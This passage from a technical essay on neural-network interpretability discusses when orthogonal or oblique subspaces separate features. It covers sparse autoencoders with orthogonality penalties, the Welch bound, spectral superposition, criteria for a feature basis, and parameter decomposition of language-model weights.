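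They then replaced the contents of individual subspaces with those from two altered prompts. One used an invented name throughout, so the model had no stored knowledge about the person. The other used an invented name only in the false statement, so the statement no longer applied to the person in the question. One 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of stored knowledge. Replacing its contents with those from the first altered prompt made the model always give the false answer, while replacing them with those from the second had no effect. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the false statement. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mainly affected the use of either stored knowledge or the false statement.

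This is good evidence that orthogonal subspaces can separate some functions in language models. But because the method considers only rotations, it cannot show whether oblique subspaces would separate them better. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller subspaces, and suggest that assuming orthogonality may be one reason. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns many local regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, instead of assuming that a single division suits the whole space.

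### Which data favour one variable per neuron

The difference between softplus and tanh units raises the question of when separate functions should line up with individual neurons. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) answer this question for an idealised linear network. The network must reconstruct its input variables perfectly using neurons with nonnegative outputs, while keeping its activations and weights as small as possible. They call the network modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

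The result depends on how much each neuron must add to its output to avoid negative values. Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s and t, each range from −1 to 1. Separate neurons for s and t each need an offset of 1, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed neuron that computes s + t needs an offset of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once, for a penalty of 4. If the data never include that combination and the lowest value of s + t is −1.2, the penalty is 1.44, so mixing has the lower penalty. The other penalty terms are the same either way.

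Dorrell and colleagues extend this comparison to every possible mixture and derive an exact condition. For two uncorrelated variables with this range, the best network is modular exactly when the smallest convex shape around the data contains the circle of radius 1. For other data, an ellipse determined by the variables' minimum values and correlations replaces the circle. If every combination of extreme values occurs, the best network is modular even if the variables are correlated. Modularity therefore depends on whether the variables can take their extreme values together, which is a weaker requirement than statistical independence.

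In one simulation, removing a single data point changed the best network from modular to mixed. Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. Dorrell and colleagues trained one to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations of the two made individual neurons mix these variables much more than removing other combinations did. This sensitivity to single points depends on requiring perfect reconstruction. Networks that could trade accuracy for a lower penalty were not affected by very rare points.

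The theory may help explain why single units separated the tasks in softplus networks but not in tanh networks, since only softplus outputs are always positive. The comparison is loose because Saha and colleagues studied whole tasks in networks trained under different conditions.

If neurons could have negative outputs, rotating the activations would not change the loss, so minimizing the loss would not favor giving each neuron its own variable. The loss would then have an exact solution in which the writing directions for two variables are perpendicular only if the variables are uncorrelated. If each variable has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the loss gives activations and weights equal importance, the best directions are about 102 degrees apart. The network can still read both variables perfectly, and an oblique projection can remove either one without changing the reading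 of the other.

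## More concepts than dimensions: sparse dictionaries with an orthogonality penalty

A network in superposition stores more features than an activation has dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Oblique projections also fail if the writing directions of the other features span the space. To read one feature without interference, the reading direction must be perpendicular to all of those directions, and only the zero vector is. Researchers therefore accept some overlap and rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are present at a time.

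### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which uses the list to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + b

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, usually scaled to length one. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constant vectors e and b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

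The first term measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. TopK autoencoders instead keep the K largest entries of f and set the rest to zero. The researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary has, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that this number is distinct from the number of features in the network, which nobody knows.

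Even a perfect dictionary would not make the strengths easy to read. If x is a sum of dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, its projection onto d₁ is

d₁·x = f₁ + f₂(d₁·d₂) + f₃(d₁·d₃) + …

Everything after f₁ is interference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a remedy called "explaining away", in which evidence for a feature counts for less if other active features already account for it. A ReLU encoder computes each feature's strength separately, so it must rely on well-chosen reading directions and a constant that suppresses weak readings.

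### How small the overlap can be

The Welch bound, from 1974, limits how close to orthogonal a large set of directions can be. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is at least

(n/d − 1)/(n − 1)

The experiments in *Superposition Without Interference?* use a dictionary of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. For these sizes, the bound is about 0.00042, which gives a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.0205. If 20 features are each active with a strength of 1, and their overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, the other 19 typically shift the reading of any one of them by √19 × 0.0205, or about 0.09.

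An error of 9% may be tolerable. Random directions would do almost as well, with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0208, so training can improve the average only slightly. Training can make more difference to the closest pairs, because trained dictionaries contain many directions that are far more similar than random ones would be.

### Five features in a plane

The small network that Elhage and colleagues trained to store five features in two dimensions shows how overlap affects spectral axes. When the features were equally important and each was present 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The table shows the projections onto all five directions, numbered in order around the pentagon, when the active features have a strength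 of 1.

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU identifies the active features correctly in the top two rows. In the bottom row, it leaves only feature 2, although the features present are 1 and 3. No other method could do better from the activation alone, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activation as feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. This mistake does little harm overall because two features are rarely present at once.

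The spectral axes don't help find the five directions. The outer product wwᵀ of a unit vector w is the matrix that projects onto w. Adding the outer products of the five directions gives 2.5 times the identity matrix, so every nonzero vector in the plane is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. No particular axes are determined, as was the case for shape and colour with equal variance. The same is true of the principal components if the features vary independently and equally. If feature 1 varies more than the others, the leading component lies along it, but the second is 18 degrees from the nearest feature.

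Individual features are poor units for ablation here. If only feature 3 is present, ablating the direction of feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 3 from 1 to 0.35. Removing the whole plane avoids this problem, as long as the network's other features are perpendicular to it.

### Shared eigenspaces as units

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, build a theory around such shared subspaces. If the columns of W are the feature directions, they study the frame operator

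F = WWᵀ

which is the sum of the features' outer products. An eigenspace of F contains all the eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, so it can have several dimensions. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, and features in different ones do not overlap.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The frame operator F has an eigenvalue of 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the axis. Renumbering the features does not change F, so a researcher can find the two groups without knowing which features belong together. A list of the five directions would leave out this grouping.

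The theory uses a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature occupies. For features of equal length, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between the feature and every feature, including itself. Each feature in the pentagon occupies 1/2.5, or 0.4, of a dimension, and the five shares add up to the two dimensions available. Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the shares add up to the full number of dimensions, every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace. The outer products of the features in each eigenspace also add up to a multiple of the identity on that eigenspace, as they do for the pentagon.

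Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 small networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In all of them, the features' shares of the dimensions added up to nearly the full number. When features were very rare, a few of them spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed the condition only in these small networks, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to such models.

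Separate groups of features can also share an eigenspace if their eigenvalues are tied. Suppose a fourth dimension holds another opposite pair, day and night. Its eigenvalue is also 2, so both pairs fall into one two-dimensional eigenspace even though they do not overlap. To separate them, we have to look at the angles between individual features again. Elhage and colleagues' networks tended to arrange features in opposite pairs under a wide range of conditions, so such ties could be common.

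Features can also share an eigenspace without being related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference, which reflects a relationship such as the order of the days of the week, from incidental interference, in which unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together. If "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" pointed in opposite directions, their eigenspace would look the same as that of heads and tails.

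### Training a model around a penalised dictionary

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf try to reduce the overlap itself. Their theorem concerns an intervention that changes the strength of one feature by δ. It compares the output of an ideal model, which knows every feature's true strength, with that of a model that reads each strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. With n features, of which K are active at random with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ², the average squared difference between the two sets of output probabilities is at most

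½ × a² × (n − 1)μ × (Kσ² + δ²)

Here μ is the average squared cosine between different dictionary directions, and a measures how strongly the outputs depend on the features. The limit on the error is lower when the directions overlap less.

The limit is too loose to be of much use for a dictionary of this size. By the Welch bound, (n − 1)μ is at least n/d − 1, which is about 27 for Gemma's dictionary. Raising one feature by 1 changes each of the other 65,535 readings by only about 0.02, but the squares of those changes add up to about 27. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the theorem is useful only if the outputs depend very weakly on the features.

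In the theorem's idealised model, which is linear until the final softmax, two perpendicular features also could not interact as a and b do in the AND example. A TopK autoencoder does not fit this model either, because it discards nearly all of the small unwanted readings. The theorem is a reason to expect less overlap to help, but the experiment is needed to test this.

The researchers further trained an existing TopK autoencoder on mathematical word problems, adding a penalty on the squared inner products between dictionary directions. They then froze the dictionary and inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it with only 20 features active at a time. They adjusted the model's attention weights and the encoder to work with the frozen dictionary. They did this with three penalty strengths and once without the penalty. Accuracy on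 a standard set of word problems did not differ significantly between the four models.

To test interventions, they found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 problems about a man or boy. Whenever the original name's feature became active, they switched it off and switched on another name's feature. With 12 original names, 11 replacements for each and 30 problems, there were 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the orthogonality penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared, and arithmetic accuracy was again similar for all four models.

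They also compared the answers before and after each swap. In the table, "words kept" is the share of the original answer's words that remain in the same order, and "feature change" measures how much dictionary use differs between the two answers. A clean swap should score high on words kept and low on feature change.

| Penalty | Words kept | Feature change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
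| Weak | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Medium | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| Strong | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strong penalty did slightly better than none, but the weak and medium penalties did worse on both measures. The reported uncertainty comes from resampling the test problems. Only one model was trained at each strength, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance in training.

The improvement in inserting names is larger, and results from Llama 3.2 1B give it some support. In that model, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties removed the old name more reliably. For animals, the rates were similar without the penalty (90.6%) and with the strongest penalty (93.4%).

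Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the unchanged arithmetic is weaker evidence of isolation, because the correct answer does not depend on the person's name. A stricter test would change a concept that the calculation uses and check that everything else stayed the same. The model with the strongest penalty also used about two thirds as many dictionary features as the model with no penalty, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer features that could interfere.

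Because the researchers adapted the model to the dictionary, the experiment mainly shows that a model can be trained to have more nearly orthogonal features with little loss of performance on this task. It provides much less evidence about how the original Gemma 2 2B stored its features. The features kept their meanings across all four penalty settings, which suggests that training moved existing concepts further apart without replacing them.

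### Absorbed and merged features

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) applies an orthogonality penalty to the dictionary, without changing the language model, to correct two faults in ordinary dictionaries. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond in cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for words starting with E may respond to every such word except "elephant", because the "elephant" feature has taken over that information. In feature composition, two independent features, such as "red" and "square", merge into a single feature for "red square".

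The training objective encourages absorption because it penalises the sum of feature strengths. Suppose the activation for "elephant" is the sum of a direction p for "starts with E" and a perpendicular direction q for the rest of the word's meaning, each with a strength of 1. Using both directions gives a total strength of 2, while a single direction halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in a dictionary that minimises the usual objective, no feature is active only when another feature is also active. The dictionary must therefore break up a hierarchy such as "dog" within "animal", even if the network represents both levels.

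The merged "elephant" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so penalising overlap discourages absorption. At each training step, OrtSAE divides the dictionary into random groups of 8,192 directions, finds each direction's most similar neighbour within its group, and penalises the square of the cosine between them. Miller and colleagues instead penalised every overlap among a random sample of 1,024 directions.

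At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 70 active features, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. The table gives the results for layer 20. BatchTopK is the ordinary autoencoder that OrtSAE is based on. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smallest must capture general features, and has no orthogonality penalty.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption |
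|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half and explained almost as much variance as the ordinary autoencoder. But the Matryoshka dictionary had much less absorption than OrtSAE despite its greater overlap, so orthogonality cannot be the only thing that reduces absorption. The same was true in Llama 3 8B.

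The fall in composition is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues measured it by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the dictionary directions and recording how much of their variance it could explain. Directions that are far apart are harder to rebuild from a small shared set, whatever they mean, so the penalty would tend to lower this score even if the features were no more basic. The 9% of OrtSAE's features with no close match in the ordinary dictionary could likewise be discoveries or artefacts of the penalty.

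RAVEL is the most relevant test of separability. It changes one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city belongs to, and checks whether the model's answers about the entity's other attributes stay the same. OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK all scored about the same. Making the dictionary more orthogonal did not make it easier to change one attribute without affecting the others, perhaps because the same network responded to the changes in every case.

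### When overlap carries information

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between directions can help a network when features are correlated, whereas the case for a penalty treats overlap as either noise or a fault of training. Suppose two words always appear together, and a small autoencoder stores each as a vector of length 1/√2 along the same direction. When both are present, each word's reading gets ½ from itself and ½ from the other, giving the correct value of 1. Perpendicular directions would need an extra dimension and twice the total squared weight. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights, therefore favours the overlap.

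They tested the idea by training autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, related words such as sports terms and proper names formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas".

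An orthogonality penalty could push such directions apart, and the dictionary would then misrepresent how the network stores them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) holds that features in real networks are rarely independent, so it includes correlated features in its artificial test data. A penalty could also distort the circle of weekdays, because the directions for neighbouring days overlap.

The objection is weaker when the network has enough dimensions for its features. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, correlated features were orthogonal when there were enough dimensions and close together when there were too few. The autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations also stored the features orthogonally when given 12 dimensions. The right amount of overlap therefore depends on the network and the data, which a penalty of fixed strength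 does not adjust for.

Overlap prevents separate control even when it is useful. In the example of two words that always appear together, adding one of them to the activation raises the readings of both by ½. This does no harm to the network, because its data never contain one word without the other, but it prevents a researcher from changing only one of them.

### Why there is no single correct dictionary

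In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a sufficiently large dictionary would contain a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 directions.

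Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed information. In a dictionary of 1,536 directions, 657 had no close match among the 768 directions of the next smaller one. Adding features that had a close match usually made the reconstructions worse, because the same information was then counted twice. Replacing the smaller dictionary's matching features with them avoided this problem.

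To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues later used the same method to measure composition. With 2,304 directions and an average of four active at a time, the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

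Sparsity explains why large dictionaries combine features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six directions are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two active features. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, uses only one active feature per coloured shape. Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary would keep dividing its categories until every distinct direction in the data had its own feature. The number of features a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how many the dictionary was set to have.

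These experiments give strong evidence that dictionary size affects which features appear, at least in the two language models Leask and colleagues studied. They are less conclusive about which features are basic. The smaller set left 45% of the variance unexplained. A direction for Einstein might also overlap with one for scientists because the network stores related concepts close together, as Prieto and colleagues would predict, and the network might still use Einstein as a single unit when it recalls facts about him.

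Lower overlap could at least make a dictionary's descriptions unique. A theorem that Miller and colleagues restate says that if no two directions have a cosine larger than c in size, an activation has at most one exact description that uses K or fewer features, provided that

K < ½(1 + 1/c)

If every pair of Gemma's 65,536 directions had the smallest cosine the Welch bound allows, 0.0205, the guarantee would cover up to 24 active features. In OrtSAE's dictionary for layer 20, the average cosine with the nearest neighbour is 0.112, so the largest cosine is at least that, and the guarantee covers at most four active features. The autoencoder has about 70 active. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so descriptions may often be unique anyway, but the penalty is far from ensuring that they are. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so a dictionary could meet the condition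 without containing the network's own features.

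## What a feature basis would have to satisfy

A dictionary can reconstruct activations from nearly orthogonal directions, with only one way to reconstruct each activation, and still not contain the features the network uses. The cases so far suggest seven requirements for a set that does, and orthogonality is not one of them. Each requirement comes with a test that a proposed set could fail.

### Requirements on the activations

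It must be possible to reconstruct the activation from the features. Researchers test this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and measuring both the error and the change in the model's output, because a reconstruction can capture nearly all the variance and still lose much of the content. Accurate reconstruction proves little by itself, since individual neurons reconstruct every activation perfectly. In a 2026 experiment described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained sparse autoencoders with the same number of directions. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a learned direction.

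The features must also be unique, apart from their order, sign and scale. Renumbering the features changes nothing important, and neither does doubling a direction's length while halving its strength. But rotating two axes changes what an ablation removes. Uniqueness can be tested by running the method again from a different random start and matching the two sets of directions. Some sparse dictionaries fail this test badly. Passing it doesn't show that the network uses the directions, because principal components come out the same every time, unless their variances are nearly tied, even if the network doesn't use them.

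The concepts a method can recover also depend on how the data vary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an autoencoder that learns from pairs of inputs differing in a few concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them, and repeating the training would not help.

Each feature must have the right number of dimensions. The days of the week lie on a circle, so they need two, and such cases may be common. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports that most concepts in the vision models it examined have more than one dimension. A feature has too few dimensions if the effect of changing it depends on the value along another direction, as with either axis of the weekday circle. It has too many if it splits into parts that a researcher can remove separately.

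### Requirements on what the network does

Removing one feature must leave the others intact. The double dissociation index measures this for two functions, but a full test would cover every pair. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, so in practice researchers can check only a sample.

An account of the features must correctly predict the effect of removing several at once, which need not be the sum of their separate effects. When both inputs of the network that computes a AND b are 1, removing either lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. An account that includes the AND neuron predicts this, but one that treats the inputs as two independent contributions predicts a drop of 2. Testing groups of features also exposes cancellation, as it did in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries.

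Later layers must use the features. Being readable is not enough, since even an untrained random layer can make features readable that no later layer uses. Whether a feature is used can be tested by changing it and checking for the claimed effect later in the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a later layer can use a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a linear classifier's poor reading of a feature does not show that the feature is unused.

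Finally, the account must predict the results of new interventions, not just those used to build it. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim: that two things correlate, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. If ablating a direction reduces refusals on a set of prompts, that shows the ablation works on similar prompts, but the direction may not be the refusal mechanism, and the result may not hold for new ways of tricking the model. A fair test fixes the account before comparing its predictions with the results of new ablations on new prompts.

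### When orthogonality helps

Orthogonality makes several of these requirements easier to meet. When features are perpendicular, the same vector can be used to read a feature and to remove it, and removing it does not magnify errors in the activation. Perpendicular subspaces are also a sensible first guess when a network has more dimensions than it needs and its features vary independently.

A method restricted to orthogonal directions must miss or distort some features when features outnumber dimensions, when a network stores related features close together, or when two functions separate only along oblique subspaces, as motion and colour did in Saha and colleagues' networks.

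Orthogonality also cannot be a test unless the inner product is fixed in advance, because any set of linearly independent directions is orthogonal under some inner product.

### Three published sets of criteria

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, sorts claims about a feature into six levels:

1. Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a guess that ignores the activation.
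2. A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.
3. A method recovers the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale.
4. The reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour.
5. Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

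A claim at one level does not always imply those below it or support those above. A decoder may recover a feature's value even when the data do not determine the feature's direction, which meets level 2 but not level 3. A reconstruction may preserve the network's behaviour but compute it differently, which meets level 4 but not level 6.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a narrower standard based on the activations alone. They model each activation as a combination of at most K directions from a dictionary, and call the directions atoms if different combinations remain distinguishable. They prove that this holds if

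μ < 1/(2K − 1)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. With 3 active directions, the overlap must stay below 0.2. This is the uniqueness condition from the previous section in a different form, except that Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an inner product derived from the activations. They argue that orthogonality is unnecessary for telling units apart, because sparsity can do the same job.

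They score a dictionary on fidelity, the share of variance it explains, and on stability, the largest quantile of the overlaps and activity levels at which the condition still holds. On Wikipedia text in Gemma 2 2B, a TopK autoencoder with 50 active directions scored 89% on fidelity and 39% on stability. Their design, which activates a direction only when its strength passes a learned positive or negative threshold, scored 97% and 99.8%. It had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

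The stability score is hard to interpret. With 50 active directions, the condition requires the overlap to be below 1/99, or about 0.010. Under the ordinary inner product, about 37% of pairs of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would meet that limit, which is close to the TopK score. The low score may therefore mainly reflect the choice of 50. Meeting the condition guarantees that descriptions are unique, but they can be unique without it. Neurons, for example, score poorly even though every activation has exactly one description in terms of neurons. Despite its name, the score also does not measure whether a second training run would find the same directions.

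In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) derive five criteria for "atomic interpretable units" from what people need in an explanation. Ideally, each unit matches one concept and each concept has one unit. The criteria require that no two units duplicate each other, the units cover every concept, no unit mixes unrelated concepts, every unit is used, and only a few units are active on each input. Zhang and Wang say that the criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on later layers.

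The table shows where the three proposals cover the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Six levels | Atoms | Atomic interpretable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | Level 4 | Fidelity | Coverage |
| Unique and recurrent | Level 3 | Stability, in part | No duplicates, in part |
| Right dimension | None | None | None |
| Removing one spares the others | None | None | None |
| Joint removal is predictable | Level 6, in part | None | None |
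| Later layers read them | Level 5 | None | None |
| Predict new interventions | Level 6 | None | None |

The proposals disagree most over whether each feature should match a human concept. Hu and colleagues compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings down into basic parts. A few atoms matched a complete part, but more often several atoms from different layers jointly represented one. This would be a defect under Zhang and Wang's ideal, but Hu and colleagues treat it as a finding about how networks organise meaning. Their view is better for identifying which features a network uses, since those features need not have names.

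A one-to-one match can also conflict with the requirement about dimension. Seven directions, one for each day of the week, would match seven concepts exactly, but changing any one of them would disturb the others.

Zhang and Wang's criteria also depend on how finely someone divides concepts. Having too few units leaves some concepts missing or sharing a unit, while having too many produces duplicates or units that never activate. The right number is therefore partly a choice about how detailed the explanation should be, which fits with Leask and colleagues finding no dictionary size that gave canonical units.

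A score that counts every feature equally can look good even when the features that contribute most do badly. In their experiments, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contributed most were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

### Animals and attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, devised an example in which activations alone cannot determine the features. A model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, and directions in that subspace also represent 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. The same activation can then be described as a combination of a few animals or of many attributes.

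A two-dimensional version shows the problem. Let the first axis be furriness and the second size, and let

bear = (0.6, 0.8)

hamster = (0.8, −0.6)

The two animal directions are orthogonal, and so are the two attribute directions. An activation for a bear can be written exactly as 1 unit of bear, or as 0.6 units of furriness plus 0.8 units of size. The animal description is sparser, but that does not show that the network uses it.

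Suppose that one neuron in the next layer reads furriness and is used to predict whether someone with allergies will sneeze, while another reads the bear direction and is used to recall that bears hibernate. In terms of attributes, the allergy neuron has one connection and the hibernation neuron has two. In terms of animals, the allergy neuron has two and the hibernation neuron has one. Each description therefore makes some of the computation simple and the rest complicated. In Bushnaq's full example, a neuron that reads size would need connections to all 1,000 animals, and a neuron that reads "elephant" would need connections to all 50 attributes.

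Using all four directions together does not help, because adding the two descriptions gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the true activation. Halving every strength fixes the total, but then the dictionary gives furriness a strength of 0.3 while the allergy neuron reads 0.6.

One objection is that the attributes are the only real units here, since a bear is just a certain mixture of them and the model cannot represent a bear apart from its usual size and fur. Bushnaq accepts that limit, but replies that the circuits for facts about an animal still read one particular direction, which a list of attributes would leave out. The reply is convincing. But if later neurons read all four directions, nobody could set the four readings independently, because the activation has only two dimensions. In such a network, no set of features could include everything that later layers read and also allow one feature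 to be removed without affecting the others.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

If different circuits use different descriptions of the same activations, the circuits are a better place to start. In the example, the weights of the two neurons form a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its singular value decomposition gives a first input direction halfway between furriness and bear, about 27 degrees from each, and a second perpendicular to it. Both singular directions affect both neurons, so a researcher cannot remove either on a text that needs only the allergy neuron. If the matrix is instead split along the directions that the neurons read, which are 53 degrees apart, the researcher can remove the other neuron's part and keep the allergy neuron's.

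A 2023 study looked for modules among the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Changing the weights along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue quickly damages performance. But the Hessian is symmetric, so it always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, whatever modules the network contains. It also averages over the data, so it does not show which parts of the weights the network needs on a given input.

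Parameter decomposition drops the right angles and looks at each input separately. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply it as follows:

1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices uvᵀ, called subcomponents, plus a remainder. Each subcomponent reads the activation along v and writes its output along u. These directions need not be perpendicular, and there may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
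2. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. They multiply each subcomponent by a mask, which can be any number from g to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, they may remove all of it, part of it or none.
4. They choose some masks at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that does the most damage. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to keep the model's predictions the same under all these masks, while also keeping the importances and the remainder small.

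The third step is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method must count both as important.

The stricter rule also discourages splitting one general mechanism into many narrow copies, each marked as important only in its own context. Because the masks may leave unimportant subcomponents switched on, the extra copies would add their outputs to that of the correct copy and spoil the prediction.

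### What the method found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 were important at a given position in the text.

When they repeated the process with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The steady number of subcomponents is an advantage over dictionaries whose features keep splitting, but it does not show that the runs found the same subcomponents.

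The next table shows how well the model predicts text when only part of the decomposition remains. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Weights kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
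| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Small increases in loss can undo a lot of training, so the subcomponents marked as unimportant still contribute something to the model's performance. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging adversarial mask, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, compared with 67.2 when every weight is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should resist every attack, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from many inactive circuits. They aren't sure how much resistance is enough.

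Individual subcomponents often had recognisable roles, and in attention layers they usually spanned several heads. One pair of subcomponents in the second layer directs attention to recent words. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention in every head where it was substantial, while removing other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference. A singular value decomposition of each head separately could not have found this mechanism as one unit.

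The best evidence on the joint removal requirement comes from an example with brackets. After "<u,v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, and removing a different one alone lowers it to 0.243. Subtracting both drops from 0.547 would give a negative probability. Adding the changes in log odds predicts 0.048 for removing both, and the measured probability was 0.046. The match is close, but it is only one example, and a proper test would choose the scale before seeing the result.

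A second example shows why the choice of interventions matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are removed. The six form two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb. But with adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six are enough to produce "her" but not to suppress the pathways that favour other words. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, and even then such masks lowered the probability to 0.443.

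The same problem could affect other studies that use masks to find the parts of a model needed for a task, including Ahmad and colleagues' work on singular directions. A small set of parts that reproduces an answer under one kind of ablation may be a poor account of how the full model produces that answer.

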